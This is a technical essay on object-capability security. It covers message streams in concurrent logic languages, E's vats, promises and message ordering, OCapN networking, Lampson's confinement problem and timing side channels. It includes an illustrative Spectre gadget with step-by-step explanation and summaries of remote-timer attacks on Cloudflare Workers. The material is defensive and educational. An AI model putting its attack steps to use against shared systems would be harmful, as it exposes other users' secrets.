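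In *Object Oriented Programming in Concurrent Prolog* (1983), Ehud Shapiro and Akikazu Takeuchi showed that a process reading a stream can serve as an object. A counter in this style has three rules:

```
counter([incr | Rest], N)      →  counter(Rest, N + 1)
counter([value(R) | Rest], N)  →  tell R = N, and counter(Rest, N)
counter([], N)                 →  stop
```

The process looks at the beginning of its stream and waits if nothing has arrived. It then applies the rule that fits. A client that wants to know the count sends `value(R)`, where R is a new variable, and the counter replies by giving R a value. If a program starts the process `counter(S, 0)`, a client can use it like this:

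| The client tells the store | The counter's response | The process that continues |
|---|---|---|
| S = [incr \| S1] | None | `counter(S1, 1)` |
| S1 = [incr \| S2] | None | `counter(S2, 2)` |
| S2 = [value(R) \| S3] | Tells the store that R = 2 | `counter(S3, 2)` |

The count goes up without any variable changing its value, because a new process with a different number replaces each old one. Only the process itself can access its number. Choosing a rule serves as message dispatch, so this counter has everything in Miller's formula except assignment.

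### References that work only once

In the object-capability model, Alice can give Bob a reference to the counter and go on using her own. With streams this fails. Suppose Alice has the variable S3, the unfinished end of the stream, and gives Bob a copy of it:

1. Alice tells the store that S3 = [incr | A].
2. Bob tells the store that S3 = [value(Q) | B].

A list cannot begin with both `incr` and `value(Q)`, so the two constraints contradict each other. The result depends on the language; in Oz, a later language of this kind, the second sender gets an error.

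The result is worse if Bob also sends `incr`. Then S3 = [incr | A] and S3 = [incr | B] can both be true if A and B are the same list, so the store equates A and B. The count goes up by only one, even though Alice and Bob each sent a request and neither saw an error.

To share the counter, Alice must start another process, `merge(A, B, S3)`, which copies messages from streams A and B into S3 as they arrive. She keeps A and gives B to Bob. If Bob wants to share his access with Ted, he needs another merge process in front of his stream. Miller calls this the merge problem. Clients can share an object only if someone has arranged a network of merge processes, and a program can no longer freely copy a reference.

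Miller warns that his model may not fit languages based on concurrent logic or constraint programming, because it assumes that references can be reused, whereas in those languages the first message uses up an end of a stream. He adds that his examples are easy to adapt, which seems right, since a merge process provides what a copied reference would have.

Replies cause a separate difficulty, because anyone who has the variable R can give it a value, even if they were not supposed to answer. A hostile client can tell the store that R = 7 and then send `value(R)`. When the counter tells the store that R = 2, the contradiction occurs in the counter's own code, and if that stops the counter, every other client loses access to it. Languages in this family therefore added a way to share a variable for reading only. A server must also reply in a way that prevents a bad variable from stopping it.

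### From Vulcan to Joule and Oz-E

Miller worked on these problems in the 1980s, and his dissertation draws on that experience. *Logical Secrets* (1987), which he wrote with Daniel Bobrow, Dean Tribble and Jacob Levy, dealt with keeping secrets in a concurrent logic language, where ordinary data gives no protection because any process that has a list can take it apart. Miller cites the paper for the similarity between sealing and public-key encryption, and as evidence that programs in such a language can build their own trademarks.

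*Language Design and Open Systems* (1988), by Kenneth Kahn and Miller, addressed the more general question of what a programming language needs when programs with different owners interact without central control and have no reason to trust one another. It favoured actor languages and concurrent logic languages. Miller still groups these families together in the dissertation, where he sees "a curious similarity in their logic of designation" among object, lambda and concurrent logic languages.

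Vulcan was a project to combine actors with concurrent logic programming, following the approach of Shapiro and Takeuchi. It inherited the merge problem, which pure actor languages don't have because many actors can send messages to the same address. The Vulcan group responded with an abstraction called Channels. A channel keeps the useful message ordering of merge networks, but a program can copy and pass on a reference to it like any other value.

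Vulcan also changed how Miller and his colleagues thought about waiting. A process can pass a logic variable to others before the variable has a value, and only a process that needs the value has to wait for it. Joule, a capability language that Tribble, Miller and others described in 1995, combined this idea with the actor model. Its channels resemble E's promises, which stand for results that have not arrived yet, but a channel can also deliver a message to several receivers. Joule's tanks, program units that could each fail or move to another machine separately, inspired E's vats.

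Oz-E draws on concurrent-constraint programming through its parent language, Oz, which descends from both actors and concurrent logic programming. An Oz program that uses only logic variables can run many threads at once, and the result doesn't depend on their timing. Miller regards this as a way of using parallel hardware rather than as real concurrency, because such a program can't respond to outside events in whatever order they arrive. Oz handles such events with cells, whose contents can change, but threads that share a cell can have race conditions.

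The designers of Oz-E planned to label each cell with the thread that created it and to raise an error if any other thread used that cell. The error would never occur in programs that use only logic variables, or in programs whose threads exchange messages and don't share cells. Oz also needed the same repair as Java, Scheme and Smalltalk, because loaded code could use certain system names that provide authority. Oz-E was still a design when Miller described it in 2006.

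### What each tradition supplies

Miller writes that little about E is actually novel. Its sequential part resembles early Smalltalk with closures in place of classes, and its asynchronous part is an actor language. Concurrent-constraint programming contributed less to the rules of access than to the handling of results that have not arrived. None of the four traditions was sufficient without changes:

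| Tradition | What it supplies | What to remove | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Closures, which hold only the references in their scope | Opening files by name, shared top-level variables that can change | Seals or trademarks |
| Object-oriented | Objects with several operations, messages as the one way to use them, general forwarding | Global variables, operations that read private state | Initial references at creation |
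| Actor | Locality laws, parallel objects, separate references for replies | The assumption that every message arrives | Seals or trademarks, ways to handle failure |
| Concurrent-constraint | Variables that can be passed on before they have a value, answers that stay true | Cells shared between threads | Reusable references, read-only access to variables |

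## What changes when programs run concurrently or on different machines?

The connectivity rules limit which objects Bob can affect, but not when he can affect them. Miller argues that access control, which limits who may cause an effect, and concurrency control, which limits when it may happen, are parts of one problem. Both are meant to allow the interactions a program needs while preventing harmful ones. Since objects affect one another only through references, he proposes controlling timing the same way as access, by restricting what a reference can carry.

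He grants that a shared aim isn't enough reason to treat access and timing together. If every practical problem involved only one or the other, programmers would do better to keep them separate. As evidence that some problems involve both, he gives a race between messages on three machines. But timing can also go wrong in much simpler programs, including ones that do only one thing at a time.

### A balance that goes backwards

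Suppose a bank account publishes its balance through an object called a status holder. Other components register listeners, which are objects that the status holder notifies of each change:

```
function makeStatusHolder(status) {
  const listeners = []
  return {
    addListener(l) { listeners.push(l) },
    getStatus()    { return status },
    setStatus(s) {
      status = s
      for (const l of listeners) l.statusChanged(s)
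    }
  }
}
```

The balance is $4,000 and there are two listeners. The first belongs to a finance application, which deposits $1,000 whenever the balance falls below $4,000. The other belongs to a spreadsheet, which displays each balance it receives. Someone withdraws $100:

1. The account calls `setStatus(3900)`. The status holder stores 3,900 and notifies the finance application.
2. The finance application deposits $1,000 before it returns, so the account calls `setStatus(4900)` while the earlier call is still running.
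3. This inner call notifies both listeners of 4,900. The finance application does nothing, and the spreadsheet displays 4,900.
4. The inner call ends and the outer call resumes its loop. It notifies the spreadsheet of 3,900, and the spreadsheet displays that.

The account now contains $4,900, but the spreadsheet shows $3,900. Nobody attacked the program, which has only one thread. The bug occurs because the status holder runs the finance application's code in the middle of its own loop. If that code threw an exception, the loop would also end before the spreadsheet received anything.

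### Consistency or progress

With several threads, the usual protection is a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time. Miller tries a series of versions of the status holder in Java and finds a fault in each:

| Version | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| No locks | One thread adds a listener while another is looping through the list |
| Every operation holds a lock until it ends | The publishing thread holds the status holder's lock and waits for the spreadsheet's, while the spreadsheet's thread holds that one and waits for the status holder's |
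| The lock covers only storing the status and copying the list | One thread sets 3,900 and another then sets 4,900, but the later notifications arrive first |
| Each notification has its own thread | Notifications can still arrive in the wrong order |

Two threads that wait for each other like this are deadlocked, and neither can ever continue. Copying the list avoids the deadlock in the table, but a similar one can occur if the account holds its own lock during the withdrawal and the finance application's thread needs that lock to make its deposit.

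More locking prevents more of the harmful timings, but also some that the program needs to make progress. A programmer could number the updates and make every listener sort them, but that is a lot of work for such a small object. Miller accepts that people can write correct programs with locks, but he quotes the developers of Mojo Nation, a file-sharing system, who kept alternating between deadlocks and corrupted data as they added and removed locks.

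### One message at a time

E groups objects into vats. A vat has one thread of control, which handles one message at a time, and a queue of messages awaiting delivery. Code can send a message to an object in two ways:

- An **immediate call**, `carol.x()`, runs Carol's code at once, and the caller waits for it to finish.
- An **eventual send**, `carol <- x()`, puts the message in the queue of Carol's vat, and the sender carries on.

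The vat takes a message from its queue and finishes all the immediate calls that result before it takes the next one. Miller calls each of these runs a turn. To repair the status holder, a programmer changes only the loop:

`for (const l of listeners) l <- statusChanged(s)`

With all the objects in one vat, the withdrawal now goes like this:

| Turn | What happens | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|
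| 1 | The withdrawal sets the status to 3,900 | Finance 3,900; spreadsheet 3,900 |
| 2 | The finance application deposits $1,000, which sets the status to 4,900 | Spreadsheet 3,900; finance 4,900; spreadsheet 4,900 |
| 3 | The spreadsheet displays 3,900 | Finance 4,900; spreadsheet 4,900 |
| 4 | The finance application does nothing | Spreadsheet 4,900 |
| 5 | The spreadsheet displays 4,900 | Empty |

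An exception in one listener now ends only that listener's turn.

Different vats run at the same time, perhaps on different machines, but a reference to an object in another vat can be used only for eventual sends. Code outside a vat therefore can't change the vat's objects in the middle of a turn. Turns need no locks and never wait for each other, so they can't deadlock that way.

The arrangement depends on access control. Java programmers can use queues by convention, but a hostile component in the same program could start a thread and call the status holder during another component's turn. In E, code cannot start a thread inside a vat.

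Even with the queue, anyone who can register a listener can also call `setStatus` and publish a false balance. Miller prevents this by splitting the status holder into two facets, one for publishing and one for subscribing. Only the account holds the publishing facet.

### Promises and broken references

An eventual send returns before the target has received the message, so its return value is a promise, a reference to a result that may not exist yet. When the turn that handles the message ends, the promise resolves, becoming a reference to the result. If the turn ends in an exception, the promise becomes a broken reference.

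| Reference | What it leads to | Immediate call | Eventual send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | An object in the same vat | Works | Works |
| Far | An object in another vat | Error | Works |
| Promise | A result not yet known | Error | Arrives once the promise resolves |
| Broken | Nothing, because something failed | Error | Returns another broken reference |

Losing the network connection between two vats breaks all the references between them, and they stay broken after the connection returns. Some messages may have been lost, so a reference that started working again could deliver later messages without the earlier ones they depended on. To resume, the program gets a new reference from an offline capability, a form of reference it can store, and checks what has changed in the meantime.

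Programs can also use promises to delay access to an object, just as they can use a caretaker's gate to end it. E lets a program create a promise together with a resolver, an object used to set what the promise will become. If Alice gives Bob a promise for Carol and keeps the resolver, Bob's messages are held until Alice uses the resolver to release them.

### Fewer round trips

Suppose Bob and Dave are on a distant machine. Alice wants something from each of them, and then wants to send `z` to the object that Bob returns, with Dave's result as the argument:

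`r = (bob <- x()) <- z(dave <- y())`

If Alice's program waits for each answer before making the next request, this takes three round trips. Sending `x` and `y` together reduces it to two. Promise pipelining needs only one, because all three messages leave at once, with `z` addressed to the promise for Bob's result. The distant machine has both results before Alice does, so it can deliver `z` without waiting for another message from her. If a round trip takes 0.1 seconds, Alice waits 0.1 seconds instead of 0.3, and a chain of ten dependent requests would take 0.1 seconds instead of one second.

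Miller credits Barbara Liskov and Liuba Shrira with inventing the technique, which he extended from clients and servers to machines that play both roles. The saving is smaller if Bob returns an object on a third machine, since `z` then has to travel further. Alice still has to wait for an answer if she needs it to decide what to do next.

She could avoid that wait by sending code to run on the distant machine. A contributor to *Promise Pipelining*, a discussion on the Spritely Institute's forum, argued that this gives all the benefits of pipelining and more. Another replied that the host would need metering, which limits the resources the code can use, and that both machines would have to share a language for the code. Pipelining is reasonably safe without metering and works between different languages.

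### What the queue costs

Vats rule out deadlock, but programs can still get stuck in other ways. A turn that loops forever stops its whole vat. A promise can also depend on itself, a problem Miller calls datalock. In his example, a variable holds a promise for the opposite of its own value, so the message that would compute the value waits inside the promise forever.

Miller knew of only two datalock bugs among perhaps 60 programmers and two substantial systems, though he says others may have gone undetected. Such bugs usually appear every time the program runs, which makes them easier to find than deadlocks that depend on timing.

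Other code can still intervene, but now between turns. Suppose the spreadsheet, now on another machine, asks for the balance and then subscribes to changes. If a deposit arrives between the two requests, the spreadsheet gets neither the new balance nor a notification of it. Miller fixes this by making `addListener` send each new listener the current balance. More generally, programmers have to leave their data in a valid state at the end of every turn, and they can't assume something they checked in an earlier turn is still true.

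Programs also become harder to follow. A command interpreter that waits for the user to type would normally pause inside several nested calls. A turn can't pause, so the programmer has to separate the work that comes before the wait from the work that comes after it. E has an expression for this:

`when (balance) -> { display(balance) }`

The block runs in a later turn, after the promise `balance` has resolved. Any function that needs the block's result must wait in the same way, and so must that function's callers. Miller considers this an advantage because a reader can see from the arrows every place where other turns may run. He concedes that event loops may not suit some parallel work, such as tasks where many processors keep updating the same data.

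### When Bob reaches Carol too early

Now suppose that Alice, Bob and Carol are on three machines, and Carol is a collection of records. Alice deletes a record and then asks Bob to search the others:

`carol <- delete(record)`

`bob <- search(carol)`

First-in-first-out (FIFO) delivery keeps messages in order if they travel along the same reference. If Alice searched the collection herself, her search would arrive after the deletion. Bob's search takes a different route, so if the connection from Alice to Carol is slow, his search can arrive before the deletion and return the record that Alice thought she had removed.

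After Alice sent the deletion, she could no longer reach Carol in her pre-deletion state, but Bob could by using the reference Alice had passed him, so under FIFO a copied reference can be more powerful than the original.

Miller's solution is a delivery rule called E-ORDER. When Alice passes Bob a reference to Carol, Bob's messages on that reference can arrive only after the messages Alice had already sent on hers. Alice's vat enforces this by sending Bob's vat a cryptographic permission that it cannot feasibly use to reach Carol before those earlier messages do. Messages Alice sends afterwards may arrive before or after Bob's.

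A stronger rule, causal order, also applies when Bob already had a reference to Carol. If he used it in response to Alice's request, his message would still have to wait for the deletion. Miller knew of no way to enforce this between machines that distrust each other. Bob's machine already has permission to contact Carol, and it could act as if it had sent the message before receiving Alice's request.

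Miller uses this race as evidence that problems of access and timing cannot be separated. Someone who considered only access would find nothing wrong, because Alice meant to let Bob search Carol. A designer trying to fix just the timing might choose causal order, which a hostile machine can ignore. Miller says he arrived at E-ORDER only by considering both.

Miller later doubted that E-ORDER was the right default. In *Examples of E-Order being useful*, a mailing-list thread from 2020, he compared programmers' experiences under different rules. Waterken, a system by Tyler Close, guaranteed only FIFO. Its programmers waited for a reply whenever the order mattered to a third party, and Miller could not recall this causing anyone trouble. Programmers on another system, Midori, had E-ORDER but expected more predictability than it provides. Miller wrote that FIFO "may indeed be the sweet spot".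 A later post in *Conundrum*, a forum thread about message order, apparently also by Miller, describes a "retreat" to Waterken's rule. According to an earlier post in that thread, E-ORDER can fail if one of the objects is a proxy that stands in for another.

In the mailing-list thread, Ian (2020) replied that he did not consider it reasonable to let Bob's message overtake Alice's. He described how Cap'n Proto, another capability protocol, keeps messages in order when a promise resolves to an object the sender can reach by a shorter route. The protocol sends a marker along the old route and holds back new calls until the marker reaches the object.

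All of this rests on recollection, and Miller noted that nobody had easily comparable data. Still, Alice can prevent the race under FIFO by waiting for Carol to confirm the deletion before she contacts Bob, which adds a round trip. So the example shows that programmers have to think about access and timing together, but not that the protocol has to enforce both.

More recent research does combine the two in one mechanism. In *Actor Capabilities for Message Ordering (Extended Version)*, Gordon (2025) gives each reference a protocol that limits which kinds of message its holder may send and in what order. Rules for splitting a reference keep these limits in force when the holder passes it on.

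### How a reference crosses the network

Within one vat, E makes references unforgeable at the language level. Between machines, it uses a set of cryptographic protocols called Pluribus. Each vat creates a public/private key pair and is identified by a fingerprint of the public key. When a vat first makes an object available to others, it assigns the object a large random number, which Miller calls a Swiss number after the secret bank accounts.

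Suppose Alice's vat sends Bob's vat a reference to Carol:

1. Alice's vat sends the fingerprint of Carol's vat, a list of network addresses to try, and Carol's Swiss number.
2. Bob's vat contacts one of the addresses, asks for a public key and compares it with the fingerprint.
3. The machine at that address proves that it has the private key, and the two set up an encrypted connection.
4. Only then does Bob's vat reveal the Swiss number, which tells Carol's vat which object Bob may use.

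The fingerprint stops another machine from posing as Carol's, and the Swiss number stops Bob from reaching objects that nobody has given him. No central authority has to vouch for anyone. To make a first connection, people have to exchange the same three items by some other secure means, such as encrypted email. The three items form an offline capability when written as a web-style address.

Lemmer Webber (2020), in *3-vat/machine handoffs, certificates only, no handoff tables required*, proposed replacing the Swiss number with a signed certificate. Alice's machine signs a statement that Bob's machine may use a particular object that Carol's machine has already made available to Alice's. Because the certificate names its recipient, any other machine that copies it can't use it. The basic design doesn't provide E-ORDER. Lemmer Webber worked out how to add it, by naming a message that Carol's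 machine must handle first, but was unsure that the benefit would justify the complexity.

### What Alice can no longer guarantee

Cryptography protects references in transit but can't make another machine follow the object-capability rules. A hostile machine can use every reference given to any object on it. Miller suggests treating such a machine as one large object.

Loader isolation is also weaker across machines. When Alice loads a stranger's code into her own vat, she knows which references it starts with. If the stranger runs the code on another machine, she can't tell what else it is connected to.

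Inside a vat, Alice can let Bob send Ted numbers and be certain that no references get through. She loses that certainty between machines, because a reference can be written as a number, so any channel that carries data can also carry access. Bob's machine could even send its private key to Ted's machine, which could then impersonate Bob's machine completely.

Revocation also becomes less reliable. Suppose Bob reaches Carol through a caretaker that Alice has put on Carol's machine. If the network fails before Alice's `disable` message arrives, Bob keeps his access. Losing most other messages is safer because it only prevents someone from using or granting access. Miller's remedy is to make the caretaker disable itself when Carol's machine loses contact with Alice's, so Bob loses access once the failure is detected. Alice could instead run the caretaker on her own machine, but then everything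 Bob sends to Carol has to pass through that machine.

### OCapN and Spritely Goblins in 2026

In Pluribus, CapTP, the Capability Transport Protocol, carries messages between objects. Several later projects wrote their own versions, which cannot communicate with one another. OCapN, the Object Capability Network, is an effort to agree on a shared version. It combines CapTP with an address format and "netlayers", which let CapTP run over different kinds of connection, such as the anonymity network Tor.

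OCapN's project page describes it as "still pre-specification". The group plans to make the implementations by the Spritely Institute and Agoric, which works with blockchains, compatible with each other before it considers Cap'n Proto or formal standardisation. OCapN can reclaim the memory of objects that other machines no longer use, except when unused objects on different machines refer to each other in a circle.

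Spritely Goblins, the library that includes a version of the mint, provides vats, promises and CapTP. Spritely Institute's *Introducing OCapN, interoperable capabilities over the network* reports a test in which Goblins objects written in Guile and Racket, two dialects of Scheme, exchanged messages. The same project wrote both versions, so this is weaker evidence of interoperability than a test between independent teams.

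The OCapN protocol is still changing. Thompson and Lemmer-Webber's *Spritely Goblins v0.18.0* announces a release that follows a revised OCapN draft and therefore can't communicate with programs built on earlier releases. The release also fixes a "signing oracle" vulnerability in the code that authenticates addresses for one netlayer. A signing oracle is a program that attackers can induce to sign messages they choose. References across a network are unforgeable only if code like this is correct.

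kumavis, who wrote *Comparing OCapN and CapnWeb*, is developing a JavaScript version of OCapN, but it is not yet available. Cap'n Web, the system most similar to OCapN, has working code but no specification separate from that code.

Few people seem to use any of this yet. In August 2026, Lemmer-Webber named two chat programs as Goblins' primary examples, according to Guix's *IRC channel logs*. In *OCapN and Structural Authority in Agentic AI*, serefayar recommends the approach but lists a steep learning curve, immature tools and limited adoption among its drawbacks.

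## Which kinds of harm can each boundary stop?

The boundaries described so far range from a function's local variables to an encrypted connection between machines. All of them can stop one component from changing another's data, but some can't stop a component from monopolizing the processor or working out a secret.

Security specialists traditionally divide harm into three kinds. Suppose Alice and Bob have purses from the same mint:

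- **Integrity** means that no bad things happen. Bob violates it if he takes Alice's money.
- **Availability** means that good things keep happening. Bob violates it if he stops Alice from spending her money.
- **Confidentiality** means that nobody can infer what they are not supposed to know. Bob violates it if he works out Alice's balance.

In his essay on timing leaks, Miller uses this division to compare boundaries of different sizes. Extended to whole machines, the comparison looks like this:

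| Boundary around | Integrity | Availability | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closure | Yes | No, an infinite loop inside it stops its callers | Only against code that cannot measure time |
| A package | Yes, if the loader isolates it | No, for the same reason | The same, but a loader can withhold the clock from a package |
| A vat | Yes | Yes against loops, but vats in one process may compete for memory | Leaks to code in the same process that can measure time |
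| A process | Yes | Yes, and the operating system can also limit its memory | Leaks less than the boundaries inside it |
| A machine | Yes, through cryptography | Yes, though a network failure can cut it off | No shared processor, but others can time its replies |

Protecting availability requires separate threads, because code that never finishes its turn blocks everything else waiting for its thread. Splitting a program into more objects or packages doesn't help. The smallest unit that can keep running while another is stuck is a vat, or a similar unit that shares no data with others.

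Integrity can hold at every scale, and within one machine it doesn't depend on secrecy. Miller's example is Ethereum, a public blockchain where everyone can see every computation. No program on it can hold secret data, but the programs' data stays intact and they keep running under hostile conditions. Between machines, integrity does depend on some secrets, such as Swiss numbers.

### Channels outside the language

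A language specification defines what each operation does, but rarely how long it takes. Miller calls a path for information an overt channel if the specification defines it as carrying information. If Sam's code sets a shared variable to 1 and Rachel's code reads it, they have used an overt channel. Sam could also hide a message in legitimate output, for example by choosing between two equally good wordings. That channel is still overt, even though the output was meant for another purpose.

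Sam can leak information to Rachel through timing, a path that the specification doesn't mention. If Sam does this by accident, the path is a side channel. For example, an encryption routine might take slightly longer for some keys than for others, and Rachel could ask it to encrypt texts that make the difference larger. If Sam leaks on purpose, say by answering slowly for a 1 and quickly for a 0, the path is a covert channel.

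In an object-capability language, overt information travels only through references and shared variables, so two unconnected groups of objects have no overt channel between them. They may still run on the same processor and affect each other's speed. These changes in speed can reveal a program's secrets, but they cannot corrupt a correct program, because a correct program acts only on information it receives through overt channels.

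### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) asks how a customer can run someone else's program on private data without the program passing that data to the program's owner. If the program gives wrong results, the customer at least has evidence for a complaint, but a leak usually leaves no trace.

Some of the leaks he lists are obvious, such as writing the data to a file in the owner's directory. Others are harder to spot:

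- **The bill.** The owner has to receive a copy of the customer's bill, and the program can encode data in the amount.
- **File locks.** Suppose the system refuses to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. A program that can only read can then signal a 1 by holding a file open and a 0 by closing it. The owner's program receives the bit by trying to open the file. Two more files can signal that a bit is ready and that the owner has received it.
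- **System load.** The program can alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, while another program measures how fast the computer is running. However small the effect, a suitable code can get the message through, though perhaps very slowly.

Lampson proposed that a confined program may call only programs that the customer trusts or that are also confined. Forbidding all calls to other programs would prevent many of these leaks, but he considered that impractical. He also proposed that the customer determine everything observable from outside, including the bill and the load on the system. To enforce this, the operating system might have to slow the program down or make unnecessary disk accesses. Lampson acknowledged that this could be very inefficient, and suggested limiting the rate of leakage instead for customers who could accept some.

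Miller solves the overt part of the problem with loader isolation. In his dissertation Max sells a calculator program and Cassie wants to use it on her accounts:

1. Max gives his code to `makeFactory`, a function that both of them rely on. It returns a factory that contains the code and no references to anything of Max's.
2. Max sends Cassie the factory.
3. Cassie checks the factory's trademark, which only `makeFactory` can apply.
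4. Cassie asks the factory for a calculator. The loader creates one with only the references that she supplies.

The calculator cannot send Cassie's figures to Max, and two calculators cannot communicate unless she connects them. Max is protected too, because Cassie can run his code but cannot read it.

Critics nonetheless kept saying that capability systems could not confine programs. Miller and colleagues quote Paul Karger, who wrote in 1988 that such systems had "a fundamental inability to solve the confinement problem". Later in the same work, Karger explained how KeyKOS achieved confinement with factories.

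### The dispute over clearance levels

Much of this scepticism goes back to a 1984 paper by Earl Boebert about military secrecy rules. Under these rules, every user or program has a clearance level and every file has a classification level. A program may read files at or below its own level and write files at or above it, so information can flow up but never down. The ban on writing to lower levels is called the *-property, pronounced "star property".

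Boebert argued that an unmodified capability machine, meaning one with no other access checks, could not enforce this ban. Miller and colleagues retell his example with Alice and a file called Low at the lower level, and Bob and a file called High at the upper level:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Read and write | Write |
| Bob | Read | Read and write |

Every entry obeys the rules, but Bob can still get secrets out:

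1. Alice writes her capability for writing to Low into the file Low itself.
2. Bob reads Low and obtains the capability.
3. Bob reads a secret from High and writes it to Low, where Alice can read it.

The attack works only if a program can put a capability anywhere it can put data. Miller and colleagues reply that nearly all capability systems distinguish capabilities from data. Such a system can let Alice write data to High and let Bob read data from Low, while allowing no capability to pass between the levels. Step 1 may still succeed, since Alice and Low are at the same level, but step 2 fails because Bob can read data from Low but cannot obtain a capability from it.

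Miller shows how little code this takes in a programming language. In simplified JavaScript, Cassie connects the two levels like this:

```
let latest = 0
function writeUp(n) {
  if (!Number.isInteger(n)) throw "integers only"
  latest = n
}
function readDown() { return latest }
```

Cassie creates Alice and Bob from factories, so she knows they have no other connection, and gives `writeUp` to Alice and `readDown` to Bob. Alice can send Bob integers but not references, and Bob can't send Alice anything. If Cassie left out the integer check, Alice could pass Bob a reference to one of her own objects, and Bob could use it to send secrets down. Someone who analyzed only the references would miss the difference the check makes and conclude that Boebert was right.

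Boebert was right about the design he described. His argument also holds for systems such as Amoeba, in which a capability is just a string of bits, unless their designers add further protection. It holds between mutually untrusted machines for the same reason. But it does not support the general claim that capabilities cannot enforce clearance levels.

Cassie's code still leaves a covert channel. If Alice and Bob are in the same vat and Alice has a clock, Bob can signal to her by making his turns long or short.

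### How Spectre reads memory

Spectre is a family of attacks that use timing to read memory directly. In *Spectre Attacks*, Kocher, Horn and colleagues (2018) showed that the cause is a technique processors use to save time. When a processor reaches a condition that depends on slow memory, it guesses the answer and carries on. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results.

An attacker can exploit this with code such as:

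```
if (i < list.length) {
  const bit = list[i] & 1
  probe[bit * 4096]
}
```

1. The attacker runs the code many times with valid values of `i`, so the processor learns to expect that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker then chooses an `i` far beyond the end of the list. The processor guesses that the check will succeed and reads whatever is stored there, perhaps part of another component's password.
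3. One bit of that value determines which part of the array `probe` the processor loads into its cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data.
4. The processor discovers its mistake and discards the results, but the loaded data stays in the cache.
5. The attacker times a read from each of the two parts. The faster one reveals the bit.

Under the language's rules, the check failed and the code never read past the end of the list. The attack needs no bug in the victim's code and no reference to the victim. In *Spectre is here to stay*, McIlroy and colleagues (2019) drew on their work on V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. They found that hostile code could read all the memory in its own process and concluded that the Spectre flaws "defeat all language-enforced confidentiality" on the hardware of the time. Chrome stopped relying on language rules to keep secrets and began isolating code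 in separate processes.

### Code without a clock

Step 5 of the attack requires a way to measure time, which a loader can withhold. Miller proposes this for SES, an object-capability form of JavaScript also known as Hardened JavaScript. SES treats the network and the screen as objects that a program must receive from outside, and it removes free access to the clock (`Date.now()`) and to random numbers (`Math.random()`). The results of the remaining operations depend only on the code, its inputs and fixed details such as the engine version. The contents of the cache affect how long the code takes but not what it computes, so the code cannot detect what the cache contains.

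Many packages can work under this restriction, though Miller gives no figure. He lists parsers, formatters, code analysers, linear algebra packages and constraint solvers, which all receive their input at the start, calculate an answer and stop. Most programs that deal with users or networks can't work under it, and he accepts that denying them timing channels is impractical.

Hiding the system clock is not enough by itself, because other things can serve as clocks:

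- **A second thread** can count continuously in shared memory while the first reads the count.
- **A remote server** can send the time, or record when messages arrive.
- **The order of two replies** shows which operation finished first, without measuring either.
- **Timestamps in the input** show how much time has passed between calls, if the code can remember earlier calls.

Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' JavaScript on servers around the world, uses a partial version of this defence. It runs code from thousands of customers in one process to save time and memory, and relies on the language to keep each customer's code separate. It gives programs no additional threads or shared memory, and its clock advances only when a program communicates with the outside.

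Schwarzl, Borrello and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Process Isolation*, got around these restrictions by asking a remote server for the time. Network delays are much longer than the difference between a fast and a slow memory read, so they repeated the operation until the difference was large enough to measure. The attack read 120 bits an hour. Cloudflare adopted the defence they proposed, which monitors the processor for signs of Spectre and moves suspicious programs into separate processes.

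Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, then defeated that defence on the live service. The detector isolated a program only after the program finished, and they could keep one running for more than 20 hours. Their traffic to the remote timer also made the program look less suspicious. By magnifying the timing difference more effectively, they read up to 12 bits a second, 360 times the earlier rate. At that speed, reading a 256-bit key would take about 21 seconds, compared with just over two hours in the earlier attack.

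They used the attack to steal a login token from their own test program. Many web services let anyone who presents a valid token act as its owner, so a loss of confidentiality can quickly lead to a loss of integrity. In *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, Cloudflare reports that it has since blocked the attack and found no sign that anyone else had used it.

The 2026 paper concludes that nobody can stop a remote timer if the attacker's code may connect to other machines. This is consistent with Miller's claim, which covers only code without such a connection. The paper also shows that restricting the local clock does little if a program can still use the network.

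A program without a clock can still leak secrets to somebody who has one. Suppose a web server uses a hostile parser, which carries out the first four steps of the attack and then does some work that takes longer if the bit is 1. The parser never learns the bit and always returns the same answer, but the person who sent the request can learn the bit by timing the reply. Steven Lipner saw a similar difficulty in 1975. According to slides from Purdue University, he considered giving each program a virtual time that depended only on its own activity, but users would still have their own sense of time outside the system. He concluded that closing covert channels would slow computers unreasonably. Denying the parser a clock stops it from reading secrets, but a complete defence would also have to hide how long the parser takes.

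### Do nested boundaries multiply protection?

Miller argues that programs need finer boundaries than those between processes, just as people need skin even inside a house with walls. He is answering people who think process boundaries are solid enough on their own. He claims that defending boundaries at several scales at once reduces risk multiplicatively.

Miller's dissertation explains this claim with a table showing which people and programs can reach which files and devices. He imagines each row as tall as the chance that an attacker takes over that person or program, and each column as wide as the damage that misusing that file or device could do. The filled area represents the total exposure. Least authority empties some cells, and applying it again inside each remaining cell empties more.

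Suppose an organisation gives each employee access to a fifth of its assets. Each application gets a fifth of what its user can reach, and each module gets a fifth of what its application can reach. An attacker who takes over one module can reach 0.8 per cent of the assets (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008).

This calculation assumes that the fifth of the files remaining at each level is no more valuable than the rest. Often it is more valuable, because programs exist to work on what matters. If each level kept a fifth of the files but half the value, the attacker would reach 12.5 per cent of the value. Miller says he does not know how to quantify these effects.

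The calculation also assumes that the attacker stays inside the module. Each boundary depends on a platform that enforces it, and a flaw in the platform removes every boundary above it. Suppose that out of 100 attackers who take over a module, 90 get no further and the rest find deeper flaws:

| Where the deepest flaw is | Attackers | Share of assets each can reach | Contribution to the average |
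|---|---|---|---|
| The module only | 90 | 0.8% | 0.72% |
| The language engine | 7 | 4% | 0.28% |
| The program that gives applications their access | 2 | 20% | 0.40% |
| The operating system | 1 | 100% | 1.00% |

The average is 2.4 per cent, three times the simple estimate, and the single attacker who breaks the operating system accounts for more than 40 per cent of it. Adding a fourth boundary inside each module, which again leaves a fifth, would reduce the first row to about 0.14 per cent but the average only to about 1.8 per cent. Each further level helps less unless the platforms also improve.

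These numbers are invented, but flaws in language engines are common. V8's page *The V8 Sandbox* reports that every Chrome exploit caught in real use from 2021 to 2023 started with memory corruption in the process that displays web pages. In 60 per cent of cases, the fault was in V8. An attacker who can corrupt an engine's memory can bypass all closures, packages and vats in that process at once. This is a good reason to combine language boundaries with process boundaries, which depend on partly different mechanisms.

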